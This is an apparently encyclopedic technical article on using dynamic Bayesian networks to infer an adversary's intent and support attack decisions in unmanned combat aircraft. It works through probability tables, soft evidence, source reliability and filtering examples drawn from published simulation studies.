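# Dynamic Bayesian networks for situation assessment and attack decisions in unmanned combat aircraft

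## Situation assessment and Bayesian networks

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a probability model that updates its estimate of a hidden state as observations arrive. Researchers have proposed DBNs for unmanned combat aircraft (UCAVs) since at least 2006. The hidden state is usually the adversary's intent, meaning the mission an enemy aircraft or ground unit is pursuing. Because sensors can't measure intent, the network estimates the probability of each possible intent from measurements such as speed, heading and radar emissions. Those probabilities then inform the choice between attacking, defending and retreating.

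Nearly all of this work exists only in simulation. Data from real air combat are scarce, so specialists' judgement supplies much of each model.

### Four tasks aboard one aircraft

When a UCAV's radar detects an unknown aircraft, the onboard software has four jobs. Tracking links successive radar detections into one path with a position and velocity. Identification determines what the object is, such as a fighter, a reconnaissance drone or an airliner. Intent inference estimates the aircraft's mission. Response selection chooses an action, such as firing, turning away or waiting for more information.

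Tracking, identification and intent inference produce estimates, but choosing a response also requires a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be, which the estimates do not contain. *Situation assessment* means estimating what the objects in an area are, what they are doing and what they intend. *Threat assessment* is narrower and means estimating how much harm an object could do to one's own side, and how soon. A heavily armed fighter flying home low on fuel is highly capable but may pose little threat.

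Papers on UCAVs borrow their vocabulary from two older schemes. One, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides a person's awareness of a situation into three levels. In the pilot example in IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, perception is reading the altitude and heading, comprehension is combining the readings into a picture of what is happening, and projection is extending that picture into the near future. Tracking is perception. Identification and intent inference are mostly comprehension, though an estimate of intent is of little use unless it also supports a projection.

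The other scheme, which describes machines, comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US government panel that in the late 1980s sorted data fusion (the combining of data to estimate the state of something) into numbered levels. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which level 0 deals with signals, level 1 with individual objects, level 2 with relations among objects, level 3 with courses of action and their outcomes, and level 4 with the state of the fusion system itself. Tracking and identification belong to level 1, and intent spans levels 2 and 3. Threat assessment is part of level 3, and *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg) notes that the level originally had that name. Choosing a response falls under resource management, which is outside fusion.

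Although the levels are numbered, Steinberg and colleagues reject the idea that each must wait for the one below. Information can usefully flow in both directions. An aircraft's type makes some missions more likely than others, and an aircraft that behaves as if on reconnaissance is more likely to be a reconnaissance type. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), which uses a different calculus from Bayesian networks, keeps type and intent in separate modules but passes the full spread of belief about type, not just the best guess, to the intent module.

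### From Bayes' rule to a network

Bayes' rule states how an observation should change the probability of a hypothesis:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

In an invented example, 20 of every 100 unknown aircraft in an area are attacking, so the prior, the probability of attack before any further evidence, is 0.20. An aircraft on the radar then turns towards the UCAV, which attackers do 80% of the time and other aircraft 10% of the time. Out of 100 aircraft, 16 attackers and 8 others would turn, so the probability that this one is attacking is now 16/24, or about 0.67. This probability after the evidence is the posterior, written P(attack | turn), where the vertical bar means "given".

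The posterior is sensitive to how often other aircraft turn, which is the number that is easiest to neglect. If they turned 30% of the time, perhaps because an airway bends at that point, 24 of them would turn along with the same 16 attackers, and the posterior would be only 0.40.

A real assessment involves many variables, and a Bayesian network organizes them in a graph. Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy (2019), in *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)*, date the idea to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from parent nodes to child nodes without forming a loop. Each node's conditional probability table gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values.

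Consider a network with four variables: the adversary's intent (attack, defence or retreat), the aircraft's type (fighter or ground-attack), its manoeuvre (closing or not) and its radar mode (tracking one target or searching). Intent is the parent of manoeuvre. Intent and type are both parents of radar mode. The table for radar mode might hold these probabilities, again invented, that the radar is tracking:

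| Intent | Fighter | Ground-attack aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Defence | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Retreat | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Observing a tracking radar favours attack over defence by 1.6 to 1 if the aircraft is a fighter, and by 3 to 1 if it is a ground-attack aircraft. The network automatically weights the observation according to the aircraft's identification.

The graph also fixes how the tables combine. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

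P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

In the example this gives P(intent) × P(type) × P(manoeuvre | intent) × P(radar mode | intent, type). The four variables have 24 possible combinations, so a plain list of their probabilities would need 23 independent numbers, while the factored form needs 12. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. With intent and ten yes-or-no indicators that depend only on intent, the plain list needs 3,071 numbers and the network needs 32, which a panel of pilots could discuss in an afternoon.

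The saving depends on an assumption for every arrow the designer leaves out. With no arrow between manoeuvre and radar mode, the model treats the two as independent once intent and type are known. If they vary together for some other reason, the network counts the same evidence twice and produces overconfident estimates.

The arrows in such a network run from intent to evidence, although the reasoning usually runs from evidence to intent. This makes the probabilities easier for experts to estimate. A pilot can say how often an attacker would close the distance, but it is much harder to say how likely an attack is, given closure, a tracking radar and a particular type of aircraft. The network uses Bayes' rule to calculate that second probability.

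### Adding time

The network so far is a snapshot, and an adversary's intent can change in the middle of an encounter. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the snapshot at each time step, or time slice, and adds arrows from one slice to the next. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, defines it as a pair of networks. One gives the probabilities for the first slice. The other covers two neighbouring slices and states how each variable depends on its parents, which may lie in the same slice or in the one before. Repeating the second network for T slices gives the same kind of product as before, now running over time as well:

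P(all variables in slices 1 to T) = ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ,ₜ | parents of Xᵢ,ₜ)

The conditional probability tables usually stay the same from one time slice to the next, so the designer writes them only once. The network is called "dynamic" because it models a system that changes over time, though the network's structure normally stays the same.

The arrows between slices represent the transition model, which gives the probabilities that a hidden state stays the same or changes. For intent, the model is a three-by-three table. In one row, an attacker might have a probability of 0.90 of still attacking in the next slice, 0.06 of having switched to defence and 0.04 of having begun to retreat. Multiplying the posterior from one slice by this table gives the prior for the next.

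The simplest dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is the hidden Markov model, which has one hidden variable in each time slice and an observation that depends on it. Three tables describe it completely: the starting probabilities, the transition model and the probability of each observation given the hidden state. A general DBN can split the hidden state into parts. Suppose an adversary has three possible intents, four fuel levels and two radar conditions, working or damaged. A hidden Markov model must treat these as 24 combined states, with 576 entries in its transition table. If each part changes independently of the others, a DBN needs only three transition tables with 9, 16 and 4 entries, or 29 in all.

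Splitting the hidden state into several variables does not remove the computational burden. Murphy points out that hidden variables which evolve independently become dependent on each other once they share an observation, because evidence for one explanation counts against the others. With too many of these variables, exact calculation becomes intractable. Designers of airborne systems therefore have a reason to keep their networks small, besides the effort of filling in the probability tables.

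### From Pilot's Associate to the UCAV papers

The first software for situation assessment was rule-based. In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force funded Pilot's Associate, a set of programs to advise fighter pilots in flight. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five parts: one program to assess the outside world, one to assess the aircraft's own systems, two to plan tactics and the mission, and an interface connecting them all to the pilot. This division between assessment and planning matches the one between estimating a situation and deciding what to do.

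Bonissone (2013), in *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty*, a paper from about 1989 that later went online, describes two parts of the outside-world assessor. One determined the class and type of enemy aircraft, and the other scored each aircraft's value as a target from its importance, opportunity, capability and intent. Together they used about 200 rule templates. Each conclusion carried two numbers rather than a Bayesian probability. The lower number measured how far the evidence confirmed the conclusion, the upper number measured how far the evidence had failed to refute it, and the gap between them measured ignorance. A rule from P to Q could change the belief in Q but never the belief in P, whereas in a Bayesian network, evidence at either end of an arrow changes the probabilities at the other.

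Pilot's Associate never reached a front-line cockpit. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a successful demonstration by Lockheed in March 1988, in a cockpit simulation that took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could be expected to solve the speed problem, but recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting the resulting geometry proved harder, and the project had stalled by about 1991. In their closing assessment, Banks and Lizza listed reasoning under uncertainty among the areas where the research did not yet exist.

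Murphy credits the dynamic Bayesian network to a 1989 paper by Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa. Murphy's 2002 thesis showed that many separate models, from hidden Markov models to the Kalman filters that track aircraft, were special cases of dynamic Bayesian networks. It also gave general algorithms for computing with these networks. Engineers could now describe a problem as a graph and use existing software instead of inventing a new method each time.

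Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, China, became an early centre for combat applications. *Modeling air combat situation assessment by using fuzzy dynamic Bayesian network* (2006) presents a network for UCAVs that, in simulation, predicted changes in the situation and filtered noise out of the observations. In *Overview of research on assessment model of radiant threat rank*, Tang, Gao and Zhang (2007) ranked the threat from emitters. In *Multiple UAVs cooperative path planning based on dynamic bayesian network*, Guo, Gao and Xiao (2008) covered several aircraft that replanned their paths together when a threat appeared without warning. In *Autonomous optimization for multiple-target attack of multiple UCAVs based on graphical model*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2010) added the reassignment of targets among UCAVs during an attack.

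The method had already been used in this field when Cao, Zhang and Wang (2010) presented *Research on situation assessment of UCAV based on dynamic Bayesian networks* at a conference in Wuxi that September. The paper ties the network directly to autonomous decisions about attack. According to Díaz de León Torres and colleagues, the motive was that an enemy may disturb the radio signal between operator and aircraft, and the UCAV may then miss its chance to attack. The network's root node is the adversary's situation, with the values attack, defence and retreat. The survey also uses these three words for the UCAV's own possible actions, so the two uses are easy to confuse. An estimated probability of 0.8 that the adversary is attacking does not determine whether the UCAV should shoot.

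Cao, Zhang and Wang built the network's structure and probability tables by combining experts' opinions and experience with learning from data. To calculate probabilities, they converted the dynamic network into a static one and applied the junction tree algorithm, which groups variables into clusters and passes probabilities between the clusters until they are consistent. They had no initial information, so they gave all values of each node equal prior probabilities. They then recalculated with each new batch of data.

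Equal priors are a substantive choice, even though they look neutral. In the earlier example, attack had a prior of 0.20, and observing the turn raised it to 0.67. If attack, defence and retreat each had a prior of one third and the other numbers stayed the same, the same turn would raise attack to 0.80.

Cao and colleagues report that the simulated results matched their theoretical analysis and made the assessment less subjective and much more accurate. The survey describes the results as similar to those of experts. Experts had also helped to build the tables, so this similarity is weaker support than it sounds. It is a useful check that the network reproduces its makers' reasoning, but a simulation cannot show whether real adversaries behave as those makers expect.

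### Why the method appealed

Air combat data has gaps because sensors lose targets and can be jammed. A Bayesian network handles a missing observation by summing over its possible values. If no report on radar mode arrives, the entries for "tracking" and "searching" sum to one, the factor drops out of the product, and the posterior depends on whatever else is known. The rule-based software in Pilot's Associate needed a separate mechanism to fill such gaps with default values and withdraw them later. *Target Threat Assessment Based on Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2019) gives missing data as its reason for using a DBN. *Cooperative tactical recognition of dual-aircraft formation under incomplete information* reports that a Chinese method for recognising the joint tactics of two aircraft achieved a high recognition rate in simulated combat even when target information was incomplete. However,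 the sum treats a missing report as uninformative, even though its absence is itself evidence when an adversary has deliberately switched off a radar.

Engineers also liked being able to inspect how a network reached its result. If it assigns a high probability to attack, an analyst can find the table entries responsible and dispute them. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) instead uses a long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences, to predict intent from a sliding window of the enemy's recent positions, velocities and headings. That network has no entry for how often an attacker turns towards its target, so an analyst has no such figure to dispute. DBNs are still used alongside such learned models, including outside military work. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote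 Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses one to infer a robot operator's goal from control commands and gaze.

The third advantage, that a network can be used before anyone has data, probably mattered most for combat. Specialists can draw the graph and fill in the tables, then use observations to correct them. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues caution that experts may find their knowledge hard to explain and that acquiring it takes time. Their survey also found that, as of 2019, nobody had tested the Bayesian networks proposed for autonomous vehicles in real scenarios, although laboratory results were encouraging. The evidence in the Xi'an papers similarly comes from simulation, and none of them identifies a fielded aircraft that uses the method.

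## Turning sensor data and intelligence reports into evidence

The probability tables in a Bayesian network use categories such as "closing" and "tracking", but radar produces numerical distances and speeds, and intelligence officers write their reports in sentences. Designers have to choose how to convert both into evidence the network can use, and a poor choice can shift the posterior as much as a wrong probability in a table.

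### What goes in

The inputs can be of many kinds. In 2006, Bladon and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems published a model that uses radar tracks, radar cross-section, radio emissions, friend-or-foe replies, air lanes and flight plans, the known performance limits of aircraft, and intelligence about intent.

A radar track gives position, height, speed and heading. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar, which depends on its shape, materials and viewing angle as well as its size. *The Situation Assessment of UAVs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a "very small" cross-section a probability of 0.6 for a fighter and 0.1 for an airborne early-warning aircraft, so observing one favours the fighter by 6 to 1. The same network also uses emissions as evidence, giving a radar that hops between frequencies a probability of 0.9 for a jamming aircraft and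 0.2 for a fighter. These probabilities were assumed for a simulation, not measured on real aircraft.

Friend-or-foe equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. Krieg's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks* (2001), written for Australia's defence research organisation, lists three outcomes: friend, neutral and no response. No response is weak evidence of hostility, because a transponder can fail and a friendly aircraft may stay silent to avoid detection. A neutral reply is ambiguous because a hostile aircraft may be imitating one. Krieg therefore puts an extra node between the code received and the aircraft's identity, so that the network can treat the reply as certain and the identity as uncertain.

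Air lanes, flight plans and performance limits help interpret a track. An aircraft that is on a published lane when a flight plan predicts it is more likely to be an airliner, although an attacker can fly down the same lane. Performance limits exclude possibilities, since a turboprop can't fly at twice the speed of sound. Giving that speed a small likelihood for a turboprop, such as 0.001, instead of zero allows later evidence to correct a false reading. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*, show that a likelihood of zero makes a state impossible and that revising the probabilities afterwards can't bring it back, so one false speed reading would rule out the turboprop for the rest of the encounter.

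### From metres to "low", "medium" and "high"

A conditional probability table has a fixed number of rows, so it cannot list every possible value of a continuous variable such as height. Some networks describe continuous variables with formulas such as the bell curve, which requires different algorithms. Designers of combat networks have often preferred to divide the range of values into bands.

The simplest way to sort a sensor reading into categories is a hard cut-off. Suppose altitudes below 6,000 m count as low and those from 6,000 m to some higher limit count as medium. In the tables of Li and colleagues, low altitude has a probability of 0.3 for a jamming aircraft and 0.1 for a fighter, while medium altitude has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. At 5,990 m, the altitude favours the jamming aircraft by 3 to 1. If the aircraft climbs 20 m, the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1, although the climb has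 no tactical importance. For an aircraft cruising near the boundary, small errors in the radar's height measurement would make the posterior jump back and forth.

Li and colleagues avoid the jump with overlapping bands. Each height has a *fuzzy membership* in each band, a number from 0 to 1 stating how well the word fits. Membership of "low" is 1 up to 5,000 m and falls in a straight line to 0 at 7,000 m. Membership of "medium" rises from 0 at 5,000 m to 1 at 8,000 m, and "high" only begins at 10,000 m. For an aircraft at 6,000 m:

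low = 7/2 − 6,000/2,000 = 1/2

medium = 6,000/3,000 − 5/3 = 1/3

high = 0

Memberships need not add up to 1, so a second step turns them into probabilities by squaring each membership and dividing the result by the sum of the squares. Here that sum is 1/4 + 1/9 = 13/36.

| Band | Membership | Squared | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.692 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.308 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |

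The article's text prints the third membership as 1. This is a misprint, because the formula gives 0 and a membership of 1 would have made the aircraft 73% "high".

With these probabilities as weights, a height of 6,000 m favours the jamming aircraft over the fighter by about 1.8 to 1. The ratio now falls gradually from 3 to 1 at 5,000 m to 1.2 to 1 at 7,000 m. These figures depend on the choice to square. Without squaring, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a higher power would nearly restore the hard cut-off.

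The figure of 0.692 is also an unusual probability, because it expresses only uncertainty about what "low" means, and would do so even if the radar measured the height to the metre. Flight data couldn't show that it was wrong, since it doesn't predict how often anything happens. The formula leaves out the separate uncertainty from errors in the radar's height measurement, even if they are several hundred metres.

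Sorting measurements into bands discards detail, even when the bands overlap. Antonucci, in *Reliable Discretisation of Deterministic Equations in Bayesian Networks*, argues that ordinary probability tables cannot properly represent this loss. The loss had a visible effect in a mission that Li and colleagues simulated. Their reconnaissance aircraft began by climbing through low and medium altitude, and the network recognised its mission only later because the tables associate reconnaissance aircraft with high altitude. A human observer might have given some weight to the climb itself, but the network had no node for it.

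### Two meanings of soft evidence

An observation such as "0.692 low, 0.308 medium" is soft evidence, which spreads probability over several values. The two ways to enter it into the network give different answers.

One treats the numbers as likelihoods: how well the observation fits each possible value. Software does this by attaching a dummy child node to the height node and setting the child's table to those numbers. For each type of aircraft, the calculation is:

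P(type | observation) ∝ P(type) × Σ λ(height) × P(height | type)

Here λ is the likelihood, the sum runs over the three bands, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to one. If the aircraft is equally likely beforehand to be a jamming aircraft or a fighter, the sum is 0.692 × 0.3 + 0.308 × 0.6 = 0.392 for the jamming aircraft and 0.692 × 0.1 + 0.308 × 0.5 = 0.223 for the fighter. The posterior probability that it is a jamming aircraft is 0.392/(0.392 + 0.223), or 0.64.

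The other method, Jeffrey's rule, treats the numbers as the final probabilities of the bands, with everything already taken into account. The probability of a jamming aircraft would be 0.75 if the height were known to be low and 0.55 if it were known to be medium. Averaging these with weights of 0.692 and 0.308 gives 0.69.

The gap can be much wider. For an unanswered friend-or-foe query, Krieg's example uses likelihoods of 0.8 for hostile and 0.2 for friend. If one in five unknown aircraft is hostile, the posterior probability that the aircraft is hostile is 0.5. Taking the same numbers as a finished conclusion would make that probability 0.8. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) shows a similarly large gap for a medical test whose result is 80% certain.

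The right method depends on what the source reports. Likelihoods suit a sensor that reports only how well its signal fits each possibility, while Jeffrey's rule suits a source that has already combined its evidence with a suitable prior. Dividing such a source's probabilities by the network's own prior converts them into likelihoods, as Marchetti and Antonucci explain, and the dummy node then gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule.

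Mistakes are easy to make because people use the same term for different kinds of evidence. Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015), in *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, compared nine software packages and found that four used "soft evidence" to mean likelihoods, while other researchers reserve the term for fixed probabilities. One of the four was the toolbox that Li and colleagues used, so their software would probably give 0.64 in the example above.

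### Missing observations and unanswered queries

If the height is missing, the calculation omits it, just as it omits a missing radar mode, and the probability that the aircraft is a jamming aircraft stays at 0.5. This probability is unreliable if the aircraft is concealing its height.

Marchetti and Antonucci describe an alternative, conservative updating, which calculates the posterior for each possible value of the missing reading and reports the whole range. High altitude has a probability of 0.1 for a jamming aircraft and 0.4 for a fighter, so the posterior for a jamming aircraft would be 0.20 at high altitude, compared with 0.55 at medium and 0.75 at low. Few commanders could act on a range of 0.20 to 0.75, but it shows how much the single figure of 0.5 depended on assuming that the altitude reading was missing for reasons unrelated to its value.

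Where possible, it is better to make silence one of the values in the table, as Krieg does with "no response". The network should then treat silence as evidence if the UCAV has sent a query. Without a query there is no observation, so the network should sum over the possible replies.

### How far to trust a source

A sensor's errors and an adversary's behaviour can both produce a misleading observation, and it helps to keep them in separate tables. Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes an Airbus system that does so, following a military standard for identification. One table gives the probability of each sensor report for each physical condition, such as a transponder that is working or switched off. Another gives the probability of each condition for each class of object, such as friendly or enemy. Multiplying them and summing over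 the conditions gives the likelihood that the network needs:

P(report | class) = Σ P(report | condition) × P(condition | class)

In an invented example, a usable reply reaches the receiver from 90% of friendly aircraft and 5% of enemy ones. The receiver registers 95% of usable replies, and when no usable reply arrives, it still registers one 1% of the time. The probability that it registers no reply is then 0.144 for a friend and 0.943 for an enemy, so silence is about 6.5 times as likely from an enemy. If jamming cuts the usable replies to 40% and 2%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Bodenmüller's system handles jamming this way, by switching to different values in the table of conditions. It also has special values for a ship whose broadcast identity an operator has declared fake.

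The system's treatment of camera images is more doubtful, because it takes the probabilities that an image recogniser gives for each type of object and uses them directly as likelihoods. This is correct only if the recogniser started from equal priors. Otherwise the system counts the recogniser's prior as well as its own. Bodenmüller reports that the identification results met military operators' expectations, but publishes no data because the information is restricted.

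Human sources rarely come with such tables. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (Schneider, Halekotte and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method, designed for fire brigades and illustrated with an imaginary chlorine leak. Each source gets a reliability score, r. If a variable has N possible values, the reported value receives a likelihood of r, and each of the others receives (1 − r)/(N − 1). With four possible intents, a 70% reliable report that an aircraft intends to jam gives likelihoods of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, favouring jamming over each alternative by 7 to 1. With only two possible intents, the same score would give a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Adding intents to the list therefore makes every report stronger, which the designer may not notice.

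Schneider and colleagues also adjust the scores when reports conflict, adding ten percentage points to the likelihood of the more dangerous value. In their example, two equally reliable civilians disagree about whether a building is empty or has people inside. Their reports would otherwise cancel out, but the adjustment raises the probability that people are inside from 90% to 94%. This makes sense for firefighters, who lose only time by searching an empty building. In an armed aircraft, the same adjustment in favour of "hostile" would let two contradictory reports strengthen the case for shooting. The consequences of a mistake are better expressed as utilities, separately from the evidence.

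One drawback of cancelling out is that two strong reports in opposite directions leave the same posterior as no reports. Bodenmüller's system compares every pair of sources and alerts the operator if one makes a class very likely and the other makes it very unlikely, but a UCAV that has lost its radio link cannot alert an operator.

### Reports with a common origin

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the errors behind them are independent. Krieg notes that designers usually assume this, although it does not hold in general.

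Suppose that one unknown aircraft in five is hostile, and that a single radar detection has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of "hostile". The posterior probability that the aircraft is hostile is then 0.5. If a ground station and an airborne command post both relay this detection to the UCAV, and it treats the two messages as independent, the combined ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the posterior rises to 0.8. A third copy would raise it to 0.94, even though all three messages report the same detection.

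Giving the original detection its own node, with the messages as its children, corrects this. If each relay passes the report on correctly 95% of the time, one message favours "hostile" by about 3.3 to 1 and two agreeing messages by just under 4 to 1. Further copies can only confirm what the original detection was, so the ratio never exceeds 4 to 1.

This works only if each message can be traced to its source. Bodenmüller points out that tactical data links such as Link 16, the radio networks that allied forces use to share their picture of a battle, can pass on a final identification without its basis, so the receiving system can't assess the evidence behind it. Bodenmüller prefers to exchange the likelihoods from each source. These show how strong the evidence is, but the receiver still needs a label for the original detection to recognise a duplicate.

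Dependence can also arise within one aircraft. The network of Li and colleagues uses an aircraft's height as evidence of its type, and its height relative to the UCAV's as evidence of its intent. Both values come from the same measurement. If the radar reads 2,000 m too high, both are wrong, but the network still treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

### Why intelligence is different

Intelligence can set a network's prior, for example when analysts expect mostly bombers in an area, or it can enter the network as a report about a particular aircraft. Using the same intelligence in both ways counts it twice.

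Intelligence is often old. Schneider and colleagues require every observation to include a time, because a report of people in a building means something different after an evacuation. In a dynamic Bayesian network, a report belongs in the time slice it describes, and the transition model then carries its effect forward. Suppose a report raises the probability of attack from 0.5 to 0.8, and there is a 10% chance in each slice that the adversary switches between attacking and not attacking. With no further evidence, the probability falls to 0.60 after five slices and 0.53 after ten. If a slice lasts one second, an hour-old report of a planned raid would have almost no effect on the current estimate, although such plans seldom change that quickly. The plan and the current manoeuvre therefore need separate variables with separate transition models.

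Error rates are harder to estimate for intelligence sources than for sensors. Engineers can test a radar against aircraft whose identity they know, but an informant or an intercepted message may have no comparable record, and an adversary may have planted it. Marchetti and Antonucci replace the single likelihood with a range that is wider when the record is shorter. In their example, if a source was right n times out of N, its accuracy lies between n/(N + 1) and (n + 1)/(N + 1).

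If an informant warned of four out of five past attacks and gave false warnings on one out of five other occasions, and the prior probability of attack is 0.2, a new warning raises that probability to between 0.33 and 0.56. A radar with the same detection and false alarm rates, tested on 500 hostile aircraft and 500 others, would raise it to almost exactly 0.50.

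## Inferring an adversary's intent over time

Once observations are in a form the network can use, it can infer the adversary's intent from them. The network in *The Situation Assessment of UAVs* is a convenient example because Li and colleagues published its probability tables, so anyone can repeat the calculations by hand. It assesses each moment separately, so it also shows what a model loses by not using earlier observations.

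### Eleven variables

In this network, intent can be patrol, reconnaissance, jamming or assault. Arrows run from intent to the aircraft's type, its velocity and height relative to the observing UAVs, and its relative motion (approaching or leaving). The aircraft can be an airborne early-warning aircraft, a reconnaissance plane, a jamming aircraft or a fighter.

Type and relative motion are also hidden, so each has observable children. The children of type are the aircraft's velocity, height and radar cross-section, and whether its radar hops between frequencies. The children of relative motion are relative bearing and the change in distance. In total, the network has three hidden variables, eight observed variables and 75 independent probabilities.

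The arrow from intent to type may look backwards, but commanders choose aircraft to suit a mission. In the tables, fighters fly 75% of assaults and 10% of each other kind of mission. Approaching and leaving are equally likely on patrol, because an early-warning aircraft circles the area it protects, while an aircraft on an assault approaches 90% of the time. These are some of the probabilities of each observation for each intent:

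| Observation | Patrol | Reconnaissance | Jamming | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Low relative velocity | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High relative velocity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Medium relative height | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Leaving | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Approaching | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Li and colleagues simulated samples from these assumed values, learned slightly different values from the samples, and used the learned values to assess an imaginary mission.

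### Four aircraft and a ground radar

In the mission, several UAVs and a ground radar face one aircraft of each type. At first, the early-warning aircraft patrols with the fighter as its escort, the reconnaissance plane gathers information, and the jamming aircraft has no clear mission. After the reconnaissance plane discovers the radar, the jamming aircraft flies towards it and starts jamming it. Once the jamming takes effect, the fighter stops escorting the early-warning aircraft and attacks.

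For the fighter, patrol had the highest probability until the fourth moment in the simulation, when assault overtook it. For the jamming aircraft, patrol and jamming had similar probabilities at first, then jamming became more likely. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is correct and feasible because the results match the mission, but they wrote both the mission and the tables, so a match was to be expected.

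The early-warning aircraft patrolled throughout, but the network gave patrol a lower probability before the fifth moment than afterwards. Until then, the aircraft's circular path was bringing it closer to the UAVs, and an aircraft is 1.8 times as likely to approach on an assault as on patrol. A patrolling aircraft typically alternates between approaching and leaving, and one observation of each favours patrol over assault by about 2.8 to 1. A network that uses observations from only one moment can't take this alternation into account.

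The jamming aircraft had no clear mission early on, but all the probability still had to be divided among the four listed intents. Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, infer where a target is heading, and one version of their model allows for the possibility that it is heading for none of the listed destinations. An intent network could include a similar "none of these" value.

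Li and colleagues ran the same static network separately for each aircraft at each moment. Their assessment of the fighter at the fourth moment therefore does not use evidence from the first three. It also does not use evidence about the other aircraft, although in this mission the jamming is a strong sign that the fighter is about to attack.

### Predict, then update

A dynamic network gets its memory from filtering, which means estimating the current hidden state from all the evidence so far. Each time slice takes two steps. The first predicts the current intent by applying the transition model to the previous posterior:

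P(intentₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) = Σ P(intentₜ | intentₜ₋₁) × P(intentₜ₋₁ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

Here e₁ is the evidence from the first slice, e₂ the evidence from the second, and so on. The sum runs over the possible intents in the previous slice. The second step updates this prediction with the likelihood of the new evidence:

P(intentₜ | e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(eₜ | intentₜ) × P(intentₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

If a slice contains several observations that are independent given the intent, the likelihood is the product of their table entries.

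The posterior contains everything about the past that the model needs, so the aircraft can discard old observations. With four intents, it stores four probabilities, however long the encounter lasts. By contrast, the neural network in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* uses a sliding window, so anything older than the window has no effect on its prediction.

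### A fighter that turns to attack

This example assumes that type and relative motion are known, so it uses only the probabilities in the table above. The four intents start with equal priors of 0.25. In the first slice, the UCAV observes a fighter at medium relative height, slow and leaving. The likelihood of these observations is 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00375 for assault and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.021 for patrol. It is 0.003 for reconnaissance and 0.0024 for jamming, so the four likelihoods sum to 0.03015. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of assault is 0.00375/0.03015, or 0.124.

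In an invented transition model, each intent has a probability of 0.85 of continuing into the next slice and 0.05 of changing to each of the others. The predicted probability of assault is then 0.85 × 0.124 + 0.05 × 0.876, or about 0.15.

In the second slice, the fighter approaches fast at the same relative height. Its type was already counted in the first slice, so the likelihood now leaves it out and is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 for assault, 0.03 for patrol, 0.014 for reconnaissance and 0.032 for jamming. The update raises the probability of assault to 0.532, and a third slice with the same observations raises it to 0.854.

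| Step | Patrol | Reconnaissance | Jamming | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1, posterior | 0.697 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Slice 2, predicted | 0.607 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.150 |
| Slice 2, posterior | 0.360 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.532 |
| Slice 3, predicted | 0.338 | 0.079 | 0.108 | 0.476 |
| Slice 3, posterior | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.854 |

The static network would have given assault a probability of 0.947 as soon as the fighter turned, because it starts from equal priors every time. It would therefore detect a real attack sooner. But if the fighter slowed and turned away again in the third slice, the static estimate would drop back to 0.124.

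Treating the aircraft's type as known matters more at the start of the example than at the end. Suppose an aircraft is at medium height, with a very small radar cross-section and a fixed radar frequency. These readings are more than 50 times as likely for a fighter as for any other type if the aircraft is fast, but only about 3 times as likely for a fighter as for a reconnaissance plane if it is slow. Inferring the type from the slow aircraft's readings would give assault a probability of about 0.05 in the first slice, instead of 0.124.

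### Counting the same fact twice

The aircraft is still a fighter in the second slice. A program that entered every observation again in each slice would multiply the probability of assault by 0.75 and those of the other intents by 0.1 a second time. The probability of assault would then reach 0.895 in the second slice instead of 0.532, and 0.994 in the third instead of 0.854, without any new information about the aircraft's type. This is the same mistake as treating copies of one radar detection as separate reports.

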